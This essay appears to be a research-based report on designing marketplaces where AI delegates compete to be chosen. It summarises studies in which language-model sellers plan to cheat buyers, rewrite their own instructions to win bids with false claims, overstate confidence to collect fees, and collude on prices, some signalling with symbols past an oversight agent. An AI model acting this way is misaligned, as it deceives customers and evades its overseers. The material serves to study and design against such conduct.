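Under that rule, prices show which treatment a seller would rather provide. A seller that charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so if it seeks profit, it gives everyone the cheap one. A buyer can then expect 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 from staying out. A seller that charges 5 and 9 earns 3 either way and has no reason to cheat. If it is honest, a buyer can expect 0.5 × (10 − 5) + 0.5 × (10 − 9) = 3.

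GPT-5.1 sellers set average prices of 4 and 7 when they had no stated goal, and 5 and 9 when the experimenters told them to maximise their own payoff. In markets that lasted one round, all buyers bought at 4 and 7, and none bought at 5 and 9. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives behind them. Buyers were right to avoid the sellers that charged 5 and 9, many of which planned to cheat, but wrong to buy at 4 and 7.

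When the market lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers took part. Erlei and Meub compare the results with those of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, who ran nearly the same experiment with people in 2011. The table shows GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal. Their under-treatment figures measure what they planned to do with any buyer who came to them.

| Market | Buyers who bought | Major problems under-treated | Average price paid | Buyers per active seller |
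|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, people | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 1.5 |
| No rules, GPT-5.1 | 77% | 100% | 4.66 | 3.0 |
| Buyers can recognise sellers, people | 85% | 64% | 5.80 | 1.5 |
| Buyers can recognise sellers, GPT-5.1 | 88% | 87% | 4.63 | 3.1 |
| Recognition and no overcharging, people | 93% | 36% | 5.58 | 1.6 |
| Recognition and no overcharging, GPT-5.1 | 99% | 99% | 2.89 | 2.6 |

Sellers competed in all of these markets. Among people, letting buyers recognise sellers reduced under-treatment only a little, and overcharging fell from 79 to 62 percent. Also ruling out overcharging brought a much larger improvement. GPT-5.1 sellers competed mainly on price, and nearly all of them still planned to under-treat. A GPT-5.1 seller that attracted any buyers served about three of the four on average, about twice as many as a human seller. A dishonest seller with slightly lower prices could therefore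 take most of the market.

Recognising sellers even seemed to harm buyers when the sellers' stated goal was their own payoff. The four buyers in a market earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned about $102 if they had all stayed out. But the gap in earnings is weak evidence that reputation does harm, because the two conditions may not have had the same mix of problems. These sellers planned to give every major problem the cheap treatment, so only minor problems could be solved, and those should have been about half of the total. The buyers' earnings and prices imply that 48 percent of treatments worked when buyers could recognise sellers and 69 percent when they couldn't.

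The sellers' instructions mattered far more than the market's rules. When the experimenters told sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, planned under-treatment fell below 5 percent. Where overcharging was possible, these sellers earned less money, making 0.93 per round when buyers could recognise them, compared with 2.17 for sellers with no stated goal. Where overcharging was ruled out, they earned more than sellers with no stated goal, at 1.15 compared with 0.87.

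All four sellers in each market had the same instructions, so this result doesn't show whether honesty is rewarded when fair sellers compete with selfish ones. In the markets without overcharging, the fair sellers also charged about twice as much as the others. Buyers looking for low prices might well have deserted a fair seller competing with three selfish ones. A designer would have to mix the two kinds in one market to find out.

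### When the generous partner has less to offer

People also reward things other than generosity. In *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues asked people to choose between a rich, stingy partner and a poor, generous one. In an earlier game, the rich partner had given someone $50 out of $250, and the poor one had given $25 out of $50. Each would start the next game with the same amount as before, and the participant would receive whatever the chosen partner gave. Of 87 students, 66 percent chose the rich partner, although they rated the poor one as more moral. In an online version played for real money, with cents instead of dollars, 69 percent of 99 people chose the rich partner.

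Raihani and Barclay found that people often preferred the poor, fair partner, especially when the partners' wealth was likely to change. In the newer experiments, wealth stayed the same and the game lasted one round, so the rich, stingy partner would probably give twice as much as the poor, fair one. People may value fairness mainly when they cannot count on a partner staying rich.

The same participants then chose between two other people, one who had picked the rich partner and one who had picked the generous partner. This time 68 percent of the students and 72 percent of the online group preferred the person who had picked the generous partner. The students knew that both people would have $100 to share, so the two differed only in their likely generosity.

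Their inference was reasonable, because in a further experiment people who picked the generous partner gave away 43 cents of a dollar on average, and those who picked the rich one gave 33. Dhaliwal and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose a theatre gets 6 per order from a large print shop and 4 from a small, devoted one. Treating either printer well costs the theatre 1 per order. The large shop is likely to drop the theatre after three orders, while the small one will stay for seven. An honest theatre therefore gains 3 × (6 − 1) = 15 from the large shop and 7 × (4 − 1) = 21 from the small one. A theatre that never pays its bills will lose either printer after one order, so it prefers the large shop, where that order is worth 6 instead of 4. Only a theatre that expects to keep its printer has a reason to choose the small shop.

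People use this only some of the time. In two of the experiments, participants' choice of partner depended on how much their reputation stood to gain. But in another, 70 percent of participants chose the rich partner when Dhaliwal and colleagues told them that potential partners would see their choice, and 72 percent did when the choice was private.

A large shop with a mediocre record may therefore beat a small one with an excellent record, even among managers who admire reliability. A marketplace could give records more influence by grouping shops with similar prices and capacity, so that managers compare shops that differ mainly in how well they keep their promises. In another of the experiments, 88 percent of people chose a partner who was both rich and generous when one was available.

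### An audit with matched offers

A designer can measure what choosers reward by showing them pairs of offers that are identical except for one feature. Suppose two print shops offer to print 2,000 programmes at the same price, but one delivers 5 percent of its orders late and the other 25 percent. If choosers pick the first shop about half the time, they aren't rewarding its better record. If they pick it more often, the designer can raise its price until they no longer prefer it.

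The following results are invented. Each row shows what happens when the more reliable shop charges more than its rival.

| Extra price for the more reliable shop | Managers who choose it |
|---|---|
| £0 | 95% |
| £20 | 88% |
| £40 | 73% |
| £60 | 50% |
| £80 | 27% |

These managers are indifferent when the more reliable shop charges £60 extra, so the better record is worth £60 to them. The figures follow a standard model of choice, in which the odds of picking the more reliable shop are e^(0.05 × (60 − extra price)). A designer can fit this model to the results to estimate the value of a record even if no tested price splits choosers evenly. With 100 choices at extra prices near £60, the estimate would be accurate to within about £8.

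The designer can then compare the £60 with what reliability is worth to the theatre. If late programmes cost it £300 in sales, reducing the chance of a late delivery by 20 percentage points saves £60 on average, so these managers value the record correctly. If the audit had given £10, the marketplace might need to explain the records better, for example by showing the expected cost of a late delivery beside each price.

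The £60 also has to cover what reliability costs the shop. Say keeping the press free for delays costs £25 an order, and the shop adds this to its price. It then earns the same on each order as its less reliable rival, and managers choose it 85 percent of the time. Suppose some theatres use AI agents to choose, and these agents respond to price as managers do but value the better record at only £10. They choose the reliable shop 32 percent of the time. If managers and agents each place half the orders, the reliable shop wins 59 percent of them. If agents place 80 percent, it wins only 43 percent, and its owner has a reason to stop keeping the press free. A designer should therefore test each kind of chooser separately and weight the results by how many orders each kind places.

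The same method can estimate how much speed is worth in pounds. Suppose the AI agents receive two identical offers a minute apart and choose the earlier one 78 percent of the time. Under the same model, arriving first is worth about £25, more than twice as much as the better record. A delegate that skips the schedule check to reply sooner would gain orders, even though more of its deliveries would be late. Bansal and colleagues' experiment does not settle this comparison, but a designer could make it in an afternoon.

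Other pairs can test for weaknesses that the experiments found. The designer could change a shop's description while keeping its record the same. The designer could also label one delegate as AI, since people in Jiang and colleagues' study avoided labelled bots at first. The names and order should be random, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Some tests should offer 20 shops instead of two, because a chooser that weighs two offers carefully may stop at the first acceptable one when there are many.

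The designer should rely on what people choose rather than what they say matters to them. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite evidence that people claim to value kindness in friends and partners more than their choices suggest. A marketplace shouldn't show real customers invented delivery records, but it can offer random discounts at its own expense and see how many customers give up a better record to save £10 or £20. AI shopping agents are easier to test because they can choose repeatedly among made-up offers without putting real orders at risk. Their choices may also change whenever the company behind them updates the model, so the designer should repeat the test after every update.

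## Keeping delegates honest while they compete

If theatre managers will pay extra for a reliable printer, delegates gain from being reliable, but also from only seeming reliable. A delegate can give realistic dates and free proofs during the trial, win the season's contract, and then promise every customer delivery on Friday, whether or not that is realistic. Barclay and Willer found that people were sceptical of generosity when a dishonest giver had more to gain from it. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the human candidates kept their promises less reliably than the bots did.

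Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, tested how much a generous act persuades others to trust someone. People chose between a generous and a mean split of some money, and others later decided whether to trust them. Only some of the givers knew when they chose that their choice might affect this decision. Some could only reveal or conceal their choice, while others could lie about it. A generous choice persuaded people more when the giver had not known it might matter and could not lie about it. Those who chose the mean split lied when they could, then proved untrustworthy. The theatre manager would therefore learn more from orders that a shop filled before it knew she was interested than from its trial order.

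### When honesty is worth more than one betrayal

An honest delegate earns the print shop 3 on an order and a dishonest one earns 5, so one betrayal earns an extra 2. The owner has to weigh that gain against the present value of staying eligible for the manager's orders, which is what the later profits are worth to him today. Honesty is more profitable if that value, multiplied by the chance that the manager discovers the betrayal and leaves, is more than 2.

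Suppose that after each satisfactory order, the theatre has an 80 percent chance of placing another. The shop can then expect 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 more orders, worth 12 if we ignore interest. The manager always notices a late delivery, so a false date gains the shop 2 but costs it 12 in future orders. Suppose that using cheap ink also saves 2, but she notices it only one time in ten, so it costs the shop only 1.2 on average. A delegate that cares about profit would deliver on time and use the cheap ink.

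Staying eligible may also be worth less than 12. If the shop could fill the same press time with other work at a profit of 2 per order, losing the theatre would cost it only 4. An owner who considers only the next order would value staying eligible at only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the theatre is about to close permanently, the delegate gains by cheating on the last order, even if it has been honest until then.

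A long contract can create the same problem, and competition before it starts can't replace the manager's freedom to leave once it is running. Suppose she commits to seven orders and, if all goes well, has an even chance of renewing, which would be worth 20 to the shop. By cheating on all seven orders, the shop gains 14 and loses an average of 10 from the missed renewal, so it comes out ahead. If she can leave after any order, cheating on the first one gains the shop 2 but loses it the 18 it would have earned on the other six, as well as the 10.

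### Gifts that a dishonest shop cannot afford

A gift is evidence of honesty if it costs more than a dishonest shop would gain from being chosen but less than an honest one would gain. In the earlier example, the dishonest shop would gain 5 and the honest shop 20, so a gift of 6 would be worthwhile only for the honest shop.

This calculation can fail with AI delegates, because they can close many deals before the first customer finds out it was cheated. Suppose one gift, such as free posters for a local festival, impresses every theatre in the region. An honest shop has press time for three theatres, so it gains at most 60. A dishonest delegate could promise Friday delivery to fifteen theatres in an afternoon and make 75, so it could afford a larger gift than the honest shop. If the marketplace lets new delegates serve only three theatres until their first orders arrive, the dishonest delegate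 can make only 15.

Signs of honesty that exist only in a delegate's instructions are weaker still, because anyone who obtains the instructions can copy them. Successful prompts can also spread fast. In 8 of the 10 runs of the market with token charges, Pilgrim and colleagues found that every agent left after 25 rounds descended from a single founder. If honest delegates win orders by volunteering bad news about the schedule, other owners can add that habit to their own delegates' instructions for the trial and remove it afterwards. But a delegate with copied instructions still gives up just as much when it makes a gift of 6.

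The threat of losing a reputation deters cheating less when a new identity is cheap. Suppose a shop owner can cheat on an order, register under a new name and find another customer straight away. He earns 5 per order, while an honest owner earns 3. If registration costs 2.50, the cheat pays it for every order and earns 2.50 each time, while the honest owner pays it once. The fee also discourages some honest newcomers, since a shop that expects only one order would earn 0.50 after paying it.

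### What agents learn from winning

Sales talk takes a delegate almost no effort. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what happens when AI models learn from an audience that judges them by their words alone. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 people, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

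The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain each kind of harmful content, before and after the second version of the training.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
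| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models were told to be truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and they don't closely follow success with the audience. The trained Qwen model made 40 percent more false claims about products, but its pitches beat the untrained model's in only 50.5 percent of comparisons. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. The audience also never received a product, so it could not punish a seller for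 a false claim.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) let agents change their own instructions instead. In 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's work. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and the client saw only what the bidders wrote. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. An auditing agent that could see the private profiles counted the false claims.

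Without any guidance on deception, agents running on GPT-5 won 6 percent of bids before rewriting their instructions and 48 percent afterwards. The share of their turns that contained a false claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. The other five models also won more bids and made false claims in more of their turns. False claims were already common before the rewriting, when each of the six models made at least one in 84 percent or more of its sessions. The rewriting may also have improved the bids in other ways, so the increase in false claims may not explain all of the extra wins.

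Ying and colleagues also encouraged some agents to find honest strategies. These agents could also win, and those using Gemini won every bid, but their strategies transferred less well to new scenarios. For example, Qwen agents that had learned honest strategies won 67 percent of bids in nine unfamiliar scenarios, while those that had learned deceptive ones won every bid. The agents encouraged to be honest lied in fewer turns, but those using Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that rewrote their instructions without guidance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would do. Clients also could not look up a bidder's record or drop a bidder that failed to deliver, so none of the incentives for honesty described above applied.

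### Overstating confidence

A delegate can also mislead a customer without inventing an ability, by exaggerating how likely the programmes are to arrive by Friday. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) modelled this choice over two rounds. An agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays it a fee to do the task or does the task herself. The agent gets the fee even if it fails, but it may then lose her trust in the next round. Some agents always report honestly and the rest maximise their fees. The user cannot tell which kind she has, and she sees how well an agent performs only if she hires it.

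Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the fee-maximising agents is not an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent would then exaggerate, because it could do so without losing her trust.

How often the agent exaggerates depends on how much it would lose if it failed. Suppose one failure would end the client's trust, the agent gives the current fee a weight w and the next fee a weight 1 − w, and a hard task has a 15 percent chance of success. Exaggerating earns the current fee but loses the next one 85 percent of the time. The agent therefore gains by exaggerating on every hard task if w is more than 0.85 × (1 − w), that is, if w is above about 0.46. Below that, it exaggerates only some of the time. If the client trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, it exaggerates on every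 hard task, whatever the weights. A good record can therefore make dishonesty safer, so a marketplace should keep checking even the shops with the best ratings.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. Where the theory predicted it would always exaggerate, it did so 72 percent of the time. It seems to have exaggerated less than predicted because it underestimated both how readily the user would hire it and how secure its reputation was. An agent with a better understanding of its users might exaggerate more.

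The incentive also made stated confidence less useful on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. The model was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points when asked directly and by 19.2 in the game. Its average confidence was 28.5 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones when asked directly, but only 13.9 points higher in the game. When it claimed at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent of the time in it.

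Using the model's reports from the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed the reports would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated would avoid only 29 percent of this loss. She could discount the confident reports, but she couldn't tell which of them were true. Similarly, if every shop promises Friday, the promise doesn't help a manager choose between them, and she needs a record of which shops have kept it.

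### Penalties that rely on complaints

A marketplace often cannot check whether a seller's claims are true, but it can count complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reputation penalty based only on those counts. In the paper's simulated market, AI sellers wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, sellers told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent. Rewording the instruction didn't solve the problem. When the experimenters told sellers to win at all costs but warned them that lying would damage their reputation, the rate fell below 50 percent for two of the four models and stayed above 70 percent for the other two.

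Misled buyers complain in this market, but satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, so the penalty applies only when a seller's complaint rate exceeds about 7.5 percent. Above that, the seller loses reputation in proportion to c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075), where c is the penalty's overall strength and r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. The penalty increases with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of this effect rather than measuring it.

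Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91 percent under a strong flat penalty. Without the allowance for mistakes, they kept only 89 percent. The allowance would protect small sellers less. Suppose 5 percent of orders draw mistaken complaints from satisfied customers. An honest shop that fills 200 orders a year has about a 4 percent chance of exceeding the allowance. If the shop fills only 20 orders, two complaints are enough to exceed it, and the chance of getting at least two is 26 percent.

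The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of dishonest sellers, but it barely changed how much those sellers lied. They became more honest only when the researchers followed each fall in reputation with a note telling the seller to reconsider whatever might have caused it. When the sellers kept this note in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Sellers that didn't keep it started lying again as soon as their reputations recovered.

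Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because fabrication stayed high where lying didn't hurt a seller's reputation. But those sellers never saw the note, since their reputations never fell. When the researchers showed the note in every round, sellers became more honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the note's wording may explain part of the effect. In a real market, the marketplace controls the penalty, but the owner controls the delegate's instructions and would add such a note only if he expected the penalty to cost him more than the lies earned.

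### Whether people report honestly

Complaints are also less reliable when they come from rivals. Samu and Takács (2021) studied this in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, with 234 students who played prisoner's dilemmas with assigned partners. Between games, the students could send one another positive, neutral or negative messages about other players, and they rated how much they trusted each player. Students earned more if they were rated above their five rivals and less if they were rated below them.

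Students sent more negative messages about their rivals than about others. In some groups, a student who received a message could ask a second person about the same player. This cross-checking reduced negative messages about rivals when ratings had a small effect on earnings, but not when the effect was ten times as large. It did not increase cooperation, which averaged 31 percent with cross-checking and 42 percent without. The second opinion often contradicted the first, and students sent fewer messages overall.

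Students cooperated more when competition for ratings was stronger. Cooperation averaged 44 percent when ratings mattered a lot and 32 percent when they mattered little. It still declined over time with stronger competition, but more slowly. The students earned money directly from their rank and could not choose their partners, so the result may not hold when people have to win partners.

*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes an experiment in which 160 students played in groups and sent messages about who cooperated. Two leaders then picked teams for a final game. In the competitive version, only the team that contributed more earned money for that game. Students contributed more in this version, and those who contributed more also sent a larger share of truthful messages. The link between contributing and truthfulness was not clear when both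 teams earned money.

The paper concludes that partner choice increased both cooperation and honesty. But leaders picked teams in both versions, so comparing the versions shows the effect of competition between teams rather than partner choice. The overall share of truthful messages also did not differ significantly between them. High contributors may simply have had more reason to protect a reputation system that favoured them.

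In the same experiment, messages that began "Someone told me that" were false 39 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those that began "I know that". A marketplace could therefore accept complaints only from theatres that have ordered from the shop. It could also use the courier's delivery times wherever possible, because neither a rival nor an angry customer can easily change them.

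### Bonds, continued checks and binding rules

A marketplace can make betrayal unprofitable by holding some of a shop's money, monitoring the shop after a customer chooses it, or restricting what the shop's delegate can do.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Bond or delayed payment | Money to hold, and somebody who can establish that the shop broke its promise | Betrayals that nobody can prove |
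| Continued observation | Future business worth keeping, and a name that is expensive to replace | Cheating on the last order |
| Binding constraint | A rule written in advance, and proof that the delegate cannot get around it | Conduct that the rule doesn't cover |

A bond is a deposit that the shop loses if it cheats. If the shop gains 2 by cheating and the marketplace can prove half of all betrayals, the bond has to be more than 4 per order to make cheating unprofitable. A bond works even if the theatre will never order again, and changing names doesn't help the owner, because each new name needs its own bond. Since every order has a separate bond, a delegate that cheats fifteen theatres at once puts fifteen bonds at risk. Delaying the payment until the programmes arrive has a similar effect, but the marketplace should hold the money, because if the manager holds it, she can invent a fault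 and keep half.

A manager who suspects cheap ink can leave the shop without the proof an arbiter would require. In the earlier example, losing her custom costs the shop 12, so she has to discover more than one betrayal in six to deter it. She notices cheap ink one time in ten. If the marketplace also tested the ink on 8 percent of orders and told her the result, the chance of discovery would rise to 1 − 0.9 × 0.92, or about 17 percent, just above one in six. The tests have to continue for as long as the shop can change its ink, and the shop must not know which orders the marketplace will test.

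A binding constraint, such as the one on Ao and Wu's moral AI or a program that blocks unrealistic delivery dates, works even if there is no future business to protect and no one would detect a violation later. But a constraint on the delegate's software can't stop someone in the print shop from filling the press with a cheaper brand of ink.

A bond could cover the ink only if the marketplace held it until the ink had had time to fade. If that took six months and the shop filled 100 orders in that time, a bond of 5 per order would tie up 500 of the owner's money, more than the 300 he would earn from those orders by being honest.

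## Measuring the effect and who pays for it

Suppose a marketplace publishes delivery records, lets theatre managers switch printers and takes bonds from the shops. A year later, delegates cooperate in 70 percent of deals, up from 50 percent. Competition to be chosen may have made them more trustworthy, but other changes could have produced the same increase. Even if competition caused the rise, the owners, the shops that lost the contract or people who had no part in the deals may be worse off as a result.

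### Two ways to reach 70 percent

If half of the delegates cooperate in 80 percent of their deals, the other half cooperate in 20 percent, and both groups do equal numbers of deals, the overall cooperation rate is 50 percent. If customers then move to the more cooperative group until it does five sixths of the deals, the overall rate rises to 5/6 × 80 + 1/6 × 20 = 70 percent. This rise is entirely due to sorting, because no delegate has changed its behavior. Escalation alone would produce the same rise if each group kept half of the deals and their rates rose to 90 and 50 percent.

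The designer can expect sorting alone to raise the overall rate to at most 80 percent, the rate of the better group, and to less than that if the best shops run out of press time. Sorting also concentrates the market. Escalation has no such ceiling, but its gains can reverse quickly if the reward for being chosen shrinks and delegates adjust.

Real markets will usually have both sorting and escalation. Suppose the better group's share of deals rises from 50 to 70 percent, its cooperation rate rises from 80 to 85 percent, and the other group's rate rises from 20 to 30 percent. The overall rate then rises from 50 to 68.5 percent. If only the shares had changed, it would have risen to 62 percent, so sorting accounts for 12 of the 18.5 points and escalation for 6.5. If the designer applies the change in rates first, sorting accounts for 11 points and escalation for 7.5. Neither order is more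 correct, so the simplest solution is to report the average of the two.

The split between escalation and sorting also depends on whether the designer counts shops or delegates. When a print shop's owner replaces a dishonest delegate with an honest one, the shop's behaviour changes but neither delegate's does, so the change is escalation if the unit is the shop and sorting if it is the delegate. Shops are probably the better unit because theatre managers choose between shops, but the designer should decide before seeing the results.

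Neither calculation shows the cause. Shops find it easier to keep their promises in a quiet season, and a software update could make every delegate more honest. Delegates may also behave better simply because customers can see their records.

### A test with three conditions

To find the cause, the designer can run separate test markets under Barclay and Willer's three conditions, which differ in whether customers see delegates' records and whether they can choose a delegate.

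Each market should start with copies of the same delegates and offer them the same orders. The copies should have the same instructions and no memory of other markets. They should know which condition they are in, and owners should not rewrite or replace them during the test. The following results are invented.

| Condition | Share of deals with cooperation | Cooperation rate of the average delegate |
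|---|---|---|
| Random and unseen | 50% | 50% |
| Random and seen | 58% | 58% |
| Chosen and seen | 70% | 62% |

The effect of being seen is 8 points, the difference between the first two conditions. The effect of choice is 12 points, the difference between the last two. Only 4 of those 12 points come from escalation, the rise in the average delegate's rate from 58 to 62 percent. The other 8 come from sorting, because cooperative delegates got more of the deals. A designer who compared only the first and last conditions might have credited competitive altruism with all 20 points.

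A delegate that nobody chooses leaves no evidence of how it would have behaved. To get that evidence, the marketplace can assign a tenth of the orders at random in the third condition too, without telling the delegates which ones, and calculate each delegate's rate from those orders. Random assignment also keeps a popular shop from looking more honest than it is just because it attracts the easiest customers. The designer can then repeat the third condition with a larger prize, such as a season's contract instead of a single order. If delegates behave the same way, competition for the prize is unlikely to explain the 4 points.

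All three conditions should include secret inspections, for example of the ink. In *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, Barclay warns against confusing the effects of observation with those of partner choice. In his model, observation always increased helping, but partner choice could reduce it. Suppose a print shop expects to earn 15 from future dealings with a struggling theatre, and quietly extending the theatre's credit would raise its chance of survival by 10 percentage points. That help is worth 1.5 to the shop. If the shop has an 80 percent chance of replacing the theatre with an equally good customer, the help is worth only 0.3, so the shop would no longer spend 1 on it.

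Barclay also suggests detecting hidden help by checking whether an individual's partners are in better condition than its visible help would explain. A designer could similarly check whether a shop's customers do better than expected from its published record.

The test described so far measures how a fixed set of delegates behaves. To learn what happens when owners copy successful delegates, the designer needs a longer test and a comparison market that copies delegates at random, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. For both tests, the designer should write down the main comparisons in advance. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* used the same three conditions, but the researchers did not preregister their predictions and made several analytical decisions after collecting the data. They advise readers to interpret the results with this in mind.

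### Why one large market is not enough

Deals in the same market influence one another. If one shop starts checking proofs for free, its rivals may copy it, and a single cheat can make every customer wary. Even ten thousand deals in one market could all reflect one lucky start. The designer should therefore calculate one result for each market and compare those results across conditions.

The correlation between deals in the same market measures how serious this problem is. It is 0 if deals in the same market are no more alike than deals in different markets, and 1 if every deal in a market turns out the same way. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 deals in one market provide as much information as about 5 independent deals (100/(1 + 99 × 0.2)). Ten such markets provide as much as about 48. Making each market ten times as large raises this only to about 50, whereas doubling the number of markets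 raises it to about 96.

If market results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the designer needs about 17 markets per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Detecting the 4-point escalation in the example would take about 100 markets per condition. Running that many would be impractical with human sellers but may be affordable with copies of AI delegates and simulated customers.

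The AI company Anthropic ran parallel markets on a much smaller scale in *Project Deal* (2026), with AI agents buying and selling personal belongings for 69 of its employees. It ran two versions of the market with the same people, one with every agent on Claude Opus 4.5 and one with a random mix of that model and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It ran each version twice to reduce the influence of chance. Two markets per version are too few to say much about how the mix of models affects a whole market, but Anthropic could compare how the same person fared with each model.

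### Attacks on the most generous

A candidate can improve its rank by becoming more generous or by making its rivals less generous. Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why Hate the Good Guy?*, tested whether people do the second. The Association for Psychological Science describes the experiment in *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”*. In each round, people in groups of four decided how much money to donate to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a donor got back 50 cents of each dollar donated. After each round, anyone could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 away from another player.

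Half of the groups played five rounds without an observer. The others had an observer who watched each round and then picked one player for a second game, in which that player could earn more money. Players punished generous donors more when competing to be chosen. Donations rose over the five rounds in the groups without an observer but not in the competing groups. The University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018) reports that players punished cooperators even when this reduced the benefits for the whole group.

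Barclay's explanation, in The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, is that people judge generosity by comparison. One person's large donation makes everyone else look mean, so those who can't or won't match it have a reason to discourage it. This hostility also has sources other than competition. Barclay reports that about 20 percent of all punishment in such experiments falls on the most cooperative members. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of helping, notes that people often refuse help and may dislike those who offer it.

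Pleasant and Barclay report that differences in donations, punishment of free riders and confusion do not explain their result. But they left out the middle condition of the three-way test, an observer who cannot choose. The competing groups had an observer who could choose and the other groups had no observer, so some of the hostility may have come from being watched. The result also suggests a limit on Barclay and Willer's finding that competition raises generosity, because players in that study had no way to attack a rival.

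The data file for the experiment contains rows for both individuals and group averages. Pleasant and Barclay warn that analysing them together would count the same behaviour twice.

The experiment involved people, and AI delegates may behave differently. But a delegate that wanted to discredit a generous rival could file false complaints or persuade customers that the rival's free proofs were a trick. The designer can check for this by counting the complaints that rivals file against the most generous shops and seeing whether the number rises when customers can choose.

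### Cooperation that outsiders pay for

Two print shops cooperate when their delegates agree not to undercut each other, but the theatres then pay higher prices. A designer who measures only how well delegates cooperate with one another would record this as a success. Tewolde accepts that evaluations of cooperation must also identify who benefits and who loses.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of cooperation. Five AI sellers and five AI buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten. Their instructions were to maximise profit and did not mention collusion.

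| | Sellers could send messages | Sellers could not |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| Sellers' total profit | $450.60 | $612.82 |
| Lots sold, out of 150 (rough estimate) | 43 | 79 |
| Buyers' total gain (rough estimate) | $410 | $980 |

The first two rows are Agrawal and colleagues' results. The others are calculated from them, assuming every lot sold at the average price. On these figures, communication made the buyers much worse off without helping the sellers, mostly because the two sides traded less. A designer who watched only prices would miss most of the harm. But the evidence is uncertain because the confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap.

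Pressure from management had a larger effect on prices. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Oversight alone lowered the average price to $86.24. Another agent read the sellers' messages and could punish collusion by limiting a seller's messages to five characters, although some sellers kept signalling with symbols such as a downward arrow. With both the threat and oversight, the price was $96.16, so oversight made almost no difference. Agrawal and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude lowered its prices more readily, and newer models may behave differently from both.

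The freedom to choose a partner can also make collusion easier. In *Ethical Free Riding* (2018), Gross, Leib and colleagues studied pairs of people who could earn more by coordinating their lies. Some participants could later choose whether to keep their partner, while the experimenters forced others to stay or switch. Dishonest people looked for partners who would also lie. Honest people stayed with liars and shared the profits without lying themselves. In an early poster on the study, Leib (2017) reports that honest people asked to switch more often when their partner was also honest.

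Weisel and Shalvi (2015) found in *The collaborative roots of corruption* that collaboration encourages corruption, particularly when partners collaborate on equal terms. A theatre and a print shop could similarly agree to inflate an invoice that an arts grant will reimburse. Each would be a reliable partner for the other, and both might have excellent records.

### A balance for everyone affected

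A designer can compare these gains and losses by adding them up for each party. Suppose the theatre manager commits to one print shop for a season of seven orders. Without competition, she picks a shop at random, and its delegate promises false dates on every order. The shop earns 5 per order, or 35 in total, and the manager gains nothing.

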